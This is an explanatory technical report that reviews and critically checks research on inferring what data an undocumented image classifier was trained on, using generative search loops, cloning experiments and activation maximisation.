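Choosing the highest-scoring of many descriptions tends to overstate how good the winner is. If ten descriptions all have a true relevance of 0.9, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them gets 20 hits out of 20. That description then looks perfect when it is no better than the others. Investigators can correct for this with little extra work by generating new pictures for the few best descriptions and using only those pictures to choose between them.

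More pictures take more time, however, because generating them takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 starting names and 20 pictures for each, the first round alone needs 20,000 pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing this number by putting several similar objects into one picture, so that a single query tests all of them. They note that this depends on how reliably the generator draws such combinations. A hard label also names only one class, so an object that the classifier recognises might go unnoticed next to a more prominent one.

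### The revised method

Zhang, Fang and Chang presented a revised version at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2024, under the title *Finding Input Data Domains of Image Classification Models with Hard-Label Black-Box Access*. It returns a small set of k embeddings for each class, whereas *Domain Bridge* returned a single description. Each embedding produces its own range of pictures, and the set produces a mixture of them. A class called "truck" might need one embedding for fire engines and another for pickups, because a single description that covered both but excluded cars would be hard to write.

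The set of embeddings has to be relevant, varied and meaningful, but the search in the slides by Zhang and colleagues scores only a weighted sum of relevance and variety. To keep the pictures meaningful, the researchers use only embeddings that CLIP computes from text, and they keep the number of embeddings, k, small. A large set could include a different accident in each embedding, such as sharks in one and television cabinets in another, while each embedding in a small set has to produce pictures that cover more of the class.

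The search also no longer compares children with parents. In each round, it does the following:

1. Draw several pictures from every embedding in the current set.
2. Score the embeddings and keep the best k.
3. Caption their pictures with CLIP Interrogator and refine the captions.
4. Generate variations of these texts and turn them into a larger set of new embeddings.

For a class of cars, the captions in the slides by Zhang and colleagues include a white car driving down a road, a silver car on a road and a white sports car parked on dirt. These captions describe nearly the same picture. If the search scores each embedding separately, the best k may well be versions of one idea rather than a varied set.

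Ranking all the candidates together removes the strict test in step 6, which a good description could fail because its parent's estimate was too high by chance. Sampling error remains, because the best k are still chosen from estimates.

The revision also uses the 2023 search over ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues report that on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres, the generative search takes 150 minutes and the ImageNet search about 39 seconds. The ImageNet search is much faster because its pictures already exist. When they used it first to find a starting point for the generative search, the combined time fell to 50 minutes with similar accuracy.

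These times also give a rough idea of how few pictures the generative search can make. If the processor takes about a second per picture, which is only a guess, it can make 9,000 pictures in 150 minutes. That is nine for each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, before any refinement. Starting from a handful of promising names leaves time for many more pictures per description.

The combination carries over some of the ImageNet search's mistakes. A wrong starting point, such as "entertainment center" for a class of trucks, may not do much harm if the classifier places some of the generated pictures outside the class and the enricher or the captions lead to a different description. The mistake is harder to correct when the classifier places all the pictures in the class, because nothing then prompts the search to change the description.

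### Measuring variety directly

In their work on text classifiers, Du, Fang, Chang and colleagues changed the objective to reward the average distance between pairs of embeddings in the set, instead of measuring generality by how far the examples lie from the description. Applied to pictures, this would solve the problem of the misunderstood word, because a set of nearly identical cars would score low on variety whatever text had produced it.

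Their program doesn't optimise this formula directly. It first has a language model write sentences around words from WordNet, the dictionary that also supplied ImageNet's tree, and keeps those that the classifier puts in the class under study. To estimate each sentence's radius, it then adds random noise to the sentence's embedding, turns the result back into text, and finds the most noise it can add with the label staying the same in, for example, 70% of cases. A large radius suggests that the sentence lies well inside its class.

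The program chooses the final sentences by adding up this radius, the similarity to the average sentence of the class, and the distance from the nearest other class. Favouring sentences near the average makes the set more typical but probably less varied, which works against the original aim. Measuring the distance from other classes is useful, though, and *Domain Bridge* has no equivalent. In the bean-leaf model, "leaf" might score well for all three classes, and a penalty for descriptions that fit several classes would push the search towards descriptions that distinguish them.

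### Following the probabilities

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar loop on classifiers that return probabilities. It generates one picture per round and scores it by the probability the classifier assigns to the class under study. The search begins with "a picture of a random object".

A program compares the new score with a running average of earlier ones and turns the result into a short written instruction. If the score has risen but is still very low, for instance, the instruction is to try strong variations in the subject and context. One copy of a language model then suggests changes to the description, and a second copy makes them. Neither copy receives the picture. *Domain Bridge* takes new words from captions of successful pictures, but here the language model generates them by trial and error, guided by whether the score is rising or falling, roughly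 how much further it has to rise, and the best descriptions and words so far.

Guessing works better with probabilities than it would with hard labels. In the main experiments, a description counts as promising once its picture gets a probability of 0.01 for the class being sought. With 1,000 classes, that is ten times an equal share, but the hard label would almost certainly be some other class, so the investigator would learn nothing from the attempt.

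The formula has no term for generality. Carnemolla and colleagues instead get variety from a memory. The program splits every promising description into words, draws a picture from each word alone, and keeps the five highest-scoring words in memory. In their example, a class for dog sleds might respond to huskies, snow, sleds and people in winter clothing. A single description could settle on one of these, while the list can keep several. The list doesn't show which word names the class and which words merely go with it.

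Each score comes from a single picture, so it depends heavily on luck. A description may seem to improve only because the new seed produced a clearer picture. The search reduces this risk by stopping early only after the classifier predicts the right class for ten pictures in a row. It can run for up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each on two H100 processors, so a difficult class can take more than four hours.

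Carnemolla and colleagues also tested which parts of the loop matter. On ten ImageNet classes, they measured how similar the resulting words were to the true class name. The similarity was 0.50 when the language model received only whether the score was rising or falling. It rose to 0.90 when the model also received the score's distance from its target and the memory of good words. The ten classes were probably easier than average, because the complete method scored only 0.64 and 0.49 on two networks with 30 classes.

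## How often does the loop name the right class?

Zhang and colleagues tested *Domain Bridge* on six classifiers, using the same generator, captioner and language model each time. They then compared the final description of each class with its real name. Their counts were:

| Target classifier | Classes | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 10 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 365 | 360 |
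| Facial attributes (CelebA) | 40 | "most" |
| Dishes | 100 | 97 |
| Shoe brands | 3 | 3 |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 0 |

The loop did very well on objects, scenes and dishes, but worse when the classes differed only in some detail of a face or a lung.

### Objects and scenes

The CIFAR-10 classifier was 94.9% accurate. The search started from the 1,000 ImageNet class names. For every class, it stopped within two rounds because the classifier assigned all the generated pictures to the right class. The answers for the first five classes were "planes", "car", "bird sitting on a branch", "cat" and "deer standing in a field". The researchers counted all ten answers as correct, compared with nine for their earlier search over ImageNet, which had returned "entertainment center" for trucks.

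A difference of one class in ten is too small to rank the two methods. A method that finds the right name 75% of the time would get all ten right in about 6% of tests. The answer for "deer" is better evidence that the loop adds something to the ImageNet search, because that search could only return antelopes, while the loop could get "deer" from a caption.

The test on scenes shows a much larger gap. Places365 is a collection of about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The classifier put only 54.65% of its test photographs in the right class, although the right class was among its five best guesses for 85.07%. The loop named 360 of the 365 classes correctly and the ImageNet search 159. These are the first five:

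| Class | ImageNet search | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| airfield | airliner, wing, warplane | airplane on the runway |
| airplane cabin | cinema | row of seats in an airplane |
| airport terminal | church | airport terminal |
| alcove | church, triumphal arch | room with arch frame |
| alley | streetcar | a narrow alley |

ImageNet mostly contains objects, so its nearest match for a scene is often an object in that scene, while a generator can draw the scene itself. The loop also produced the same results whether it started from the ImageNet names or from the word "place", which is some evidence that they did not depend on a lucky starting point.

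The loop could name nearly every class of a classifier that is wrong almost half the time because the search only needs pictures that the classifier can classify easily. Many real photographs are ambiguous, but a generator prompted with "a narrow alley" usually draws an obvious alley.

### Deciding whether a name is right

Zhang and colleagues matched the answers to the class names by hand. This avoids the errors of their 2023 automatic comparison, which gave a list of cars a low score for "automobile". But a judge who already knows the right name can easily see a connection in a vague answer.

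The researchers seem to have counted matches leniently. They listed only "truck" as a mistake of the ImageNet search on CIFAR-10, so they must have accepted "hartebeest, impala, gazelle" for "deer". They also credited that search with 159 scenes, although only a few dozen of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are places, so they probably accepted objects for some scenes, perhaps including "airliner" for "airfield". They were presumably equally lenient with both methods, so the gap between 159 and 360 is probably real even if both numbers are too high.

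A vague answer can also fit another class better than the right one. Places365 has a "runway" class, so someone who had only the answer "airplane on the runway" and the list of 365 names would probably choose "runway", when the right class is "airfield". It also has an "arch" class, so "room with arch frame" could just as well lead to "arch" as to "alcove".

A blind test, in which a person pairs all 365 answers with all 365 class names, both in random order, would measure this. The person would only have to judge whether "room with arch frame" is closer to "alcove" than to any other name, not whether it is close enough to count as correct. Readers can't run this test because *Domain Bridge* lists only the first five answers for each of these two classifiers.

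### Forty attributes of a face

Zhang and colleagues published all of the loop's answers for the face classifier. This classifier is also the best test of fine detail, since all its classes concern the same subject. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "Eyeglasses" and "Smiling". The target classifier, a MobileNet, predicts yes or no separately for each attribute, with 90.12% accuracy. The loop searched for a description of the portraits that get a yes.

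The researchers say that the loop uncovered most of the attributes, but they give no number. If an answer counts as correct when it contains the attribute's name or an everyday synonym, whatever else it contains, the loop named 20 of the 40 attributes. For 13 it named something else, and for the remaining seven the answer was only "person", "man" or "woman". This table shows examples of each. The researchers left out the word "portrait" where it came with another description, because it appeared in every answer.

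| Attribute | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | person, glasses | attribute named |
| Receding_Hairline | man, receding hairline | attribute named |
| Black_Hair | woman, black hair | attribute named |
| Wearing_Lipstick | woman, red lipstick | attribute named |
| Big_Lips | woman, red lipstick | something else named |
| Bushy_Eyebrows | man, mustache | something else named |
| Pointy_Nose | man, thin face | something else named |
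| Big_Nose | man, sims 4 | something else named |
| Blurry | portrait, hyperrealism | something else named |
| No_Beard | man, tie and shirt | something else named |
| Double_Chin | person | nothing named |
| Rosy_Cheeks | woman | nothing named |
| Wearing_Necktie | man | nothing named |

Rejecting "curly hair" for Wavy_Hair and "bright makeup" for Heavy_Makeup would lower the count to 18, while accepting "short beard" for 5_o_Clock_Shadow and "beard" for Goatee would raise it to 22. Either way, the loop names about half of the classes correctly.

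The loop mostly named attributes that people mention when they describe a photograph, such as glasses, hats, earrings and hair colour. People rarely mention that someone has an oval face or narrow eyes, and a captioner trained on people's captions probably doesn't either.

Zhang and colleagues instead attribute some of the failures to the search settling on close-up portraits in its first rounds and so missing attributes such as Chubby and Wearing_Necklace, which the classifier probably recognises from the body or neck. This doesn't explain Narrow_Eyes, Oval_Face or Rosy_Cheeks, which are visible in any close-up. The explanation is also doubtful for Wearing_Necktie, because the search for No_Beard ended with portraits of men in ties.

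The answer "person" is hard to interpret without its relevance score, which the researchers do not give. If the classifier detected the attribute in nearly every portrait, the search had nothing left to improve, but if it detected the attribute in almost none, the search failed to find it. The classifier may also be at fault, since high overall accuracy doesn't show that it recognises every attribute. For example, if only 5% of the people in a collection have a double chin, a classifier that never detects one is still right 95% of the time.

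Twelve of the 40 attributes share their answer with at least one other, including those that share the plain answers "person" or "woman". Goatee and Sideburns both received "man, beard", and Mustache and Bushy_Eyebrows both received "man, mustache". An investigator who didn't know the names could not tell attributes with the same answer apart. The shared answers may still be correct, because these attributes, unlike CIFAR-10's classes, can occur together. A face can have both big lips and lipstick, and the classifier may well detect both in the same portrait.

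The answers also contain details that have little to do with the attribute. Only one attribute, Male, is about a person's sex, but 31 of the 40 answers include "man" or "woman". The answers for black, blond and brown hair all include "woman", and the one for grey hair includes "man". Zhang and colleagues think the generator happened to draw mostly women during the search for Black_Hair. An investigator could check this by generating men with black hair. If the classifier also labels them Black_Hair, "woman" doesn't belong in the description.

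The answer for Big_Nose, "man, sims 4", refers to the video game *The Sims 4*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the game's characters often have exaggerated features. The classifier may be detecting big noses in these pictures, or it may be unreliable on computer-drawn faces because it was trained on photographs. An investigator could test this by generating game characters with small noses. Either way, someone who didn't already know the attribute would be unlikely to guess it from the name of a game.

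### The necktie and the beard

Zhang and colleagues attribute the answer for No_Beard to the classifier's use of clothing, and present it as an example of how the loop can reveal overfitting or a hidden backdoor. A network could easily learn such a spurious cue if most men with ties in the training photographs were clean-shaven, because using the tie would help it get the right answer.

But if most of the men in ties that Stable Diffusion draws have no beard, the classifier could label every picture correctly from the chin alone. Under both explanations, nearly all of the generated pictures would get the label No_Beard, so the result doesn't favour either.

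No_Beard is also a very broad class. Practically all women and many men have no beard, so "woman" would probably have been just as relevant. The search ended up in a small part of the class, and the answer may include a tie only because the first successful pictures happened to include one.

The first thing to do is look at the generated pictures. If many of the men have beards and the classifier still answers No_Beard, it is making mistakes that clothing might explain. If they are all clean-shaven, the investigator needs other pictures:

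1. Generate bearded men in shirts and ties, and bearded men in T-shirts.
2. Ask a person to remove any picture without a clear beard.
3. Compare how often the classifier answers No_Beard for each group.

The classifier should make this mistake more often for the men in ties if it uses clothing, and about equally often for both groups if it uses only the chin. With 200 pictures in each group, error rates of 20% and 10% would differ by nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

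The generator could still distort this comparison by drawing shorter, neater beards on men in ties. An investigator can avoid that by editing a portrait so that only the clothes change. CelebA allows an even simpler test that needs no generator, because its photographs are labeled for both beards and neckties. The researchers could compare the classifier's error rates on real photographs of bearded men with and without ties, although CelebA may not include many bearded men in ties.

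Both explanations could be true. Stable Diffusion might usually draw men in ties without beards, and the classifier might still give some weight to the tie.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that runs this kind of check automatically. It proposes a visual attribute that a model may rely on, designs experiments to test it, and checks whether its conclusion holds for new images. For example, suppose it has concluded that a model relies on corporate settings. If some pictures without them score high and some with them score low, it looks for another explanation. *Domain Bridge* has no such step, and keeps descriptions that succeed without looking for pictures that should fail if those descriptions are right.

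### Models from Hugging Face

Zhang and colleagues also tried three models that other people uploaded to Hugging Face. One sorts pictures of food into 100 kinds of dish, and the loop identified 97 of them, including "deviled eggs" and "Greek salad". It missed French onion soup, hot and sour soup, and miso soup. The researchers think the captioner caused these misses, because it tended to list the ingredients instead of naming the soup.

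An investigator should be able to fix this fairly easily by asking a language model which soups contain those ingredients and generating pictures from each name. The loop's enricher probably never had the chance to suggest such names, because a good list of ingredients already gets hits.

The second model sorts shoes into Nike, Adidas and Converse. The loop found that the model classifies shoes and matched each class to the right brand. Randomly matching three known brands to the classes would succeed one time in six, but the loop also had to identify the brands.

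Dishes and brands are easy in one respect, because their names are common on the web. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images that must include many Greek salads and Nike shoes. A factory's classifier for faults in welded joints would be a harder test, since neither the generator nor the captioner is likely to have been trained on many examples labeled with the right terms.

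The loop can fail to name the right class when the subject is specialised. For the third model, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, it described both classes as "black and white chest x-ray images, showcasing ribs". This description identifies the data domain but not the difference between a healthy and a diseased lung.

The loop could fail because the generator doesn't draw the signs of pneumonia or because the captioner doesn't describe them. To test the captioner, an investigator could caption real X-rays of healthy and ill patients. If the captions are the same, a better generator alone won't help. The classifier might also rely on something other than the lungs, in which case even accurate medical captions could miss the difference.

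### The bean-leaf model

The bean-leaf model from the start of this topic raises the same difficulty and also shows how much a person may contribute to the result. *Domain Bridge* does not include this model, but the group examined it before that paper, with the 2023 search over ImageNet, and after it, with the revised loop of 2024.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that all three classes matched the ImageNet category "plant", with functional scores of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.72. The category contained only daisies and yellow lady's slippers (a kind of orchid), and most pictures showed both flowers and leaves, so the researchers tried two other collections. A collection of flowers scored only 0.36 on average, while Flavia, which has 1,907 pictures of 33 kinds of leaf, scored 0.83. They based their guess about bean plants on the highest-scoring kind of leaf, *Cercis chinensis*, which scored 0.90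 and belongs to the bean family.

The scores of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.72 are hard to interpret because they add up to 2.27. Functional scores are shares, so the scores of three classes can't add up to more than 1 for the same pictures. The researchers may have used different pictures for each class, perhaps only those the classifier had already assigned to it. In that case, the scores would mainly show that the classifier's answer stays the same when a picture is shifted or rotated, which is weaker evidence that the model is for plants. The difference between flowers and leaves may still be meaningful if the researchers used the same procedure for both collections.

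People also made several of the important decisions. They noticed the leaves in the pictures of flowers, chose a collection of leaves to test next, and connected *Cercis chinensis* with beans. The classifier receives only pixels, so two plants being in the same family matters only if their leaves look alike. The search ignored the word "beans" in the model's name, but the researchers who interpreted the results knew the name, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 slides that it was a hint. Without it, they might have identified the class only as "leaves".

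The 2024 slides show pictures that the revised loop generated for this model. The researchers later discovered that the same user had uploaded another copy of the model with an example input. The example can confirm what kind of picture the model expects, but one picture can't show whether the loop found the difference between healthy leaves and the two diseases.

### Evidence from other tests

A search found no independent replications of the *Domain Bridge* tests, either with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or with a newer generator. The naming results therefore come from one group, which also chose the classifiers and judged the answers.

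Du and colleagues, including Fang and Chang from the original group, report that with their method for text classifiers, the classifier put an average of about 92% of generated sentences in the intended class. This success rate measures relevance, not how often a person would give the class the right name.

The closest independent test is *UNBOX*, by Carnemolla and colleagues, who used a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, and an open language model, gpt-oss:120b. Their loop uses the classifier's probabilities, so the results are not directly comparable. They also computed how similar the five best words for each class were to its name, rather than judging by hand. The loop averaged 0.64 for a ResNet50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, while random words scored 0.03.

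No fixed similarity threshold makes a name correct, so these numbers are not success rates. Carnemolla and colleagues ran each search three times, and the standard deviation between runs on the ResNet50 was 0.09. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the face classifier, so another run might well name a somewhat different half of the attributes.

Carnemolla and colleagues also measured how well the words matched real photographs of each class. The true class names scored 0.90, while the loop's words scored only 0.56 for the ResNet50 and 0.43 for the transformer, even with a newer generator and access to probabilities.

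One failure was "howler monkey". Many of ImageNet's photographs of this animal show dense leaves, and the classifier seems to use textures and shapes that are hard to put into words. Changing the description had little effect on the probability, so the search went back and forth without converging.

Other low scores may occur even when the search succeeds. The transformer's class "space bar" responds to pictures of people typing, whether or not the key is visible. A description such as "typing at a keyboard" would describe what the classifier responds to better than the class name does, but would get a low score for similarity to that name. A person or program comparing answers with class names can't tell this kind of result from an ordinary mistake.

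## Can the generated images stand in for the missing training data?

Comparing a description with a class name takes some judgement about words, but Zhang and his co-authors also used a test that avoids this. If the descriptions of a classifier's classes are right, pictures generated from them should be similar enough to the training data to train a copy of the classifier. They trained such copies and measured how well the copies recognised real photographs. In their 2024 slides, they treat a copy's performance as an indication of how accurately they have found the data domain.

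The test can also show what a description leaves out, which measuring relevance can't. For example, a clone trained only on images of golden retrievers will probably misclassify photographs of many other dogs.

### Copying the CIFAR-10 classifier

The target was the CIFAR-10 classifier from the naming tests. The researchers had trained it on 45,000 photographs, and it was 94.9% accurate on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. In *Domain Bridge*, Zhang and colleagues cloned it as follows:

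1. Generate 500 pictures for each of the ten classes from the descriptions that the loop found.
2. Submit all 5,000 pictures to the target and record its hard labels.
3. Train a new network on the pictures and these labels.
4. Compare the new network's accuracy with the target's.

The new network was a GoogLeNet, a different design from the target's, because an investigator with black-box access wouldn't know the target's design. For comparison, the researchers made a clone with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs that the target had not been trained on. They also trained a separate model on 50,000 generated pictures, labeling each with the class it was meant to show instead of using the target's outputs.

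| Training pictures | Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 unused CIFAR-10 photographs | target | 81.3% |
| 5,000 generated pictures | target | 84.8% |
| 50,000 generated pictures | descriptions | 95.2% |

The clone trained on generated images scored 3.5 points higher than the one trained on real photographs. It did better on six of the ten classes, especially dogs (83.6% against 69.2%), but worse on automobiles (85.5% against 90.7%). Generated images usually show their subject clearly, which may help when there are only 500 examples of each class.

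The size of the lead is uncertain. With 10,000 test photographs, the standard error of the difference is only about half a point, but this doesn't include the randomness of training. Two networks trained on the same pictures can differ by more than half a point, and the researchers report a single figure for each set of pictures. The figures for real photographs are also identical, class by class, to those Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. They probably come from that experiment, so any change in the training procedure since then would affect the comparison.

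### An error in the comparison with ImageNet

*Domain Bridge* reports that a clone made from 5,000 of the images selected by the search over ImageNet reached only 35.5%, 49.3 points less than the clone made from generated images.

This figure is almost certainly a mistake. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had cloned the same target with several sets of 5,000 images. Random ImageNet images gave 35.5%. Images that the search selected gave 63.0% with the functional score alone and 72.0% with both scores. The table compares the two papers on four of the ten classes.

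| Class | ImageNet search, as given in *Domain Bridge* | Random ImageNet images, 2023 | ImageNet search, 2023 | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 35.8% | 35.8% | 76.6% | 90.4% |
| automobile | 44.6% | 44.6% | 92.9% | 85.5% |
| bird | 15.2% | 15.2% | 43.3% | 75.1% |
| truck | 23.2% | 23.2% | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| average of all ten | 35.5% | 35.5% | 72.0% | 84.8% |

The other six classes match in the same way. Separate training runs would not agree to a tenth of a percentage point on ten classes, so the researchers probably copied the wrong column into the later paper. The columns in the earlier table are unlikely to be mislabelled, because the abstract of the 2023 paper also gives 72.0% for the selected images.

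With the correct figure, the advantage of the generated images shrinks from 49.3 points to 12.8. They still did better on every class except "automobile", one of the ten, for which ImageNet has several close matches. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining gap comes from birds, horses and ships. ImageNet has few good matches for horses. The best was "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, and the second best was "football helmet".

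The correction matters when choosing between the methods because the ImageNet search is much faster, and an investigator in a hurry might accept a loss of 12.8 points but not one of 49.3. The slides for the October 2024 conference paper list the ImageNet search separately from cloning with "other datasets". In them, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generative method performs better, which is true with either figure.

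### Copying a classifier with pictures of flowers

A good clone does not prove that the descriptions are right. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues also cloned the target with 5,000 photographs of flowers, although CIFAR-10 has no class for flowers. The clone was 34.4% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

The clone can learn from flowers because the target has to put each one in some class. If the target tends to label pale flowers on a blue background "airplane", for example, those labels reveal something about how it recognises aeroplanes. The flower clone recognised 72.7% of the real aeroplanes and 68.1% of the cats, but no automobiles, horses or trucks. The target probably put few flowers in those three classes, so the clone had almost no examples of them to learn from.

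The clone made from the ImageNet search recognised 76.6% of the aeroplanes, only 3.9 points more than the flower clone. Per-class figures don't count false alarms, so a clone that answers "airplane" too often will get most real aeroplanes right. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that flowers describe "airplane" almost as well as airliners and warplanes do. The average over all ten classes is a better measure because overusing one answer lowers the scores of the others.

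Even the averages don't reliably show which images are closest in meaning. Random ImageNet images include many dogs, birds and vehicles, yet they scored only about one point higher than flowers. Caltech101, which contains photographs of about a hundred kinds of object, scored 45.5%. The researchers attribute this relatively high score to the vehicles and animals in the dataset, but the clone recognised only 0.1% of automobiles and 3.4% of dogs.

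*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* reports good clones of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on unrelated pictures, including pictures from only ten classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. Copying a classifier therefore doesn't require pictures from the right domain. They do seem to help a lot when the number of pictures is small, since 5,000 flowers gave 34.4% and 5,000 pictures from the loop's descriptions gave 84.8%. A test with a small, fixed number of pictures measures the quality of the descriptions better than one with unlimited queries.

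Cloning can also hide a wrong description, because the target supplies the labels. The target labelled the antelopes from the ImageNet search as "deer", and the clone recognised 70.3% of real deer, compared with 80.8% for the clone made from real CIFAR-10 photographs.

For the chest X-ray classifier, the loop gave the same description for both classes. If an investigator generated X-rays from this description and the target labelled some "pneumonia" and others "healthy", a clone trained on those labels could learn something about how the target separates them, even though nobody could describe the difference. A model trained without the target's labels would have to learn two classes from the same kind of image, so it could do no better than chance. Training without the target's labels is therefore the stricter test of whether descriptions separate the classes.

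### Accuracy or agreement

The 2023 paper defines a clone as a model that gives the same answer as the target for most pictures, but Zhang and colleagues measured how often the clone gives the correct answer. The two measures differ when the target makes mistakes. For example, if a face classifier wrongly answers "no beard" for bearded men in ties, a clone that repeats the error loses accuracy. A clone that gets these men right would score higher, even though it copies the target less faithfully.

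In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring the consistency rate, or how often the target and the clone agree, because it measures their similarity more accurately. The published accuracies limit this rate only loosely. If the target is right 94.9% of the time and the clone 84.8%, they could agree on between 79.7% and 89.9% of the test photographs, depending on how many mistakes they share.

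Agreement is also easier to measure than accuracy because it requires only pictures and the two models' predictions. To measure accuracy, an investigator would need labelled test pictures from the right domain, which are missing for an undocumented model. The measured agreement still depends on which pictures the investigator chooses.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 2023 cloning test on a classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which was 76.4% accurate. Clones trained on images from the ImageNet search were again much better than those trained on hand-picked collections. The researchers tested generated images only on the CIFAR-10 classifier, for which the loop had named every class correctly. The face classifier would be a more useful test, because the loop named only about half of its attributes. If the clones were as accurate on the attributes the loop missed as on those it named,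 clone accuracy would be a poor guide to whether a description is right.

### Training on generated pictures alone

The most surprising result is that the model trained on 50,000 generated pictures, without the target's answers, scored 95.2%, compared with the target's 94.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points on 10,000 test photographs, so the two were effectively tied. Even a tie would mean that a network can learn about as much from generated pictures as from a similar number of real photographs.

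In recent studies of larger classification tasks, however, generated images have been worse training data than real photographs. For *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used each of thirteen image generators, released between 2022 and 2025, to produce 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on real photographs. These classifiers did worse than those trained on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, newer generators gave worse results than older ones, even though they follow prompts more accurately. The researchers found that the newer generators produce a narrow range of attractive pictures and leave out much of the variety in real photographs.

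*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports the same trend for 100 ImageNet classes. Training on 130,000 images generated from class names gave 59.24% accuracy on real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 55.92% with version 2.1 and 52.8% with the larger XL model. Zhang and his co-authors used version 1.5, which may be the best Stable Diffusion model for this purpose, so repeating their experiment with a newer generator might well give a lower score.

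CIFAR-10 is an easier task because it has only ten broad classes. Its tiny pictures may also favour generated training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep a picture's shapes but remove its colour and texture, and others that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Generated pictures had a much smaller disadvantage with depth maps, so the shapes in them are more realistic than the textures. Shrinking a picture from 512 pixels across to CIFAR-10's 32 removes most of the fine texture, including its flaws.

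Other researchers have trained classifiers on generated pictures and matched the accuracy of training on real data, but they used real photographs, which an investigator of an undocumented classifier does not have. Resmini, Lomurno and colleagues (2025), in *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset*, report that training on generated pictures was about as accurate as training on real data, or more so, for ten collections, including CIFAR-10. They adapted Stable Diffusion 2.0 to each collection's real photographs and wrote the prompts from captions of those photographs. A classifier trained on the real data then labelled the generated pictures with its full set of class scores. The generated collections were up to 20 times as large as the originals. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) leaves the generator unchanged but gives it an altered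 real photograph along with each prompt.

It is also unclear which pictures the 95.2% accuracy was measured on. Zhang and colleagues write that the new model's accuracy "outperforms the target model's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set". They may have tested both models on CIFAR-10 photographs, or tested only the target on them and the new model on generated pictures.

The figures for single classes don't settle whether the test pictures were real or generated. The new model classified 93.8% of cats correctly, compared with 88.6% for the target. If the test pictures were real, the new model learned more about real cats from generated ones than the target did from 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which is hard to believe. But if the test pictures were generated, 95.2% seems low, because the target had classified all the pictures correctly in the last round of the search. Someone could settle this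 fairly easily by repeating the experiment, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the CIFAR-10 test photographs are both public.

A score on generated pictures could still give a rough estimate of accuracy on real ones, but not one precise enough to tell whether a model at 95.2% is better than one at 94.9%. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows that a classifier can do well on generated pictures and badly on real ones, and that no check using only generated pictures would detect this. This is possible because neural networks can easily tell the two kinds of picture apart, even when people can't. But according to the paper, normal training would almost certainly never produce such an extreme classifier, and in its experiments the error on generated pictures roughly matched the error on real ones.

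## What changes when the classifier's gradients are available?

An investigator who sees only the classifier's labels has to guess which description to try next. With access to the classifier's weights, the investigator can instead use gradients to calculate which changes to an image are likely to raise the score of a chosen class. Image generators are also neural networks, so the investigator can continue the calculation back through the generator to work out how to change the description.

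### Activation maximisation

The oldest method of this kind, activation maximisation, looks for an input that makes a chosen unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. The unit can be the output for a class or a neuron inside the network. The simplest version works directly on pixels:

1. Start with a picture of random noise.
2. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the unit's activation for every pixel.
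3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

The resulting pictures were mostly unreadable because nothing in these steps keeps the search near images of recognizable things. Thousands of tiny changes that each raise the activation a little can add up to a very strong response without forming an object. Researchers call such results "fooling" images. They are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with barely noticeable changes that make a classifier choose another class.

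One remedy is to subtract a penalty for pictures that look unnatural. The search then looks for the picture x with the highest value of

φ(x) − R(x)

where φ(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is the penalty. The difficulty is that somebody has to define "unnatural" in a formula. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a trained image generator instead. They optimised the code from which the generator draws a picture, so the search could only reach pictures that the generator was able to draw.

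The generator also limits what the search can find. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2016 method with its own newer method on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For the class "bee", the 2016 method produced images of bees and the newer one produced images of flowers. An investigator who saw only the bees would not learn that flowers without bees also activate the class. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older generator could only reproduce the kinds of pictures in its training data.

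*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) scored the picture quality of several such methods with CLIP-IQA, which computes the probability that a picture is closer to the text "Good photo." than to "Bad photo." An early method that optimises pixels scored 0.37. Another with different penalties scored 0.82, higher than the 2016 generator's 0.74. Two methods based on Stable Diffusion scored 0.89 and 0.94, but the comparison may favour them because CLIP both guides Stable Diffusion and computes the score.

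### Steering a text-to-image model

You can optimise several inputs to a text-to-image model, such as the embedding of one word, the embedding of the whole description, or the random noise from which the picture starts.

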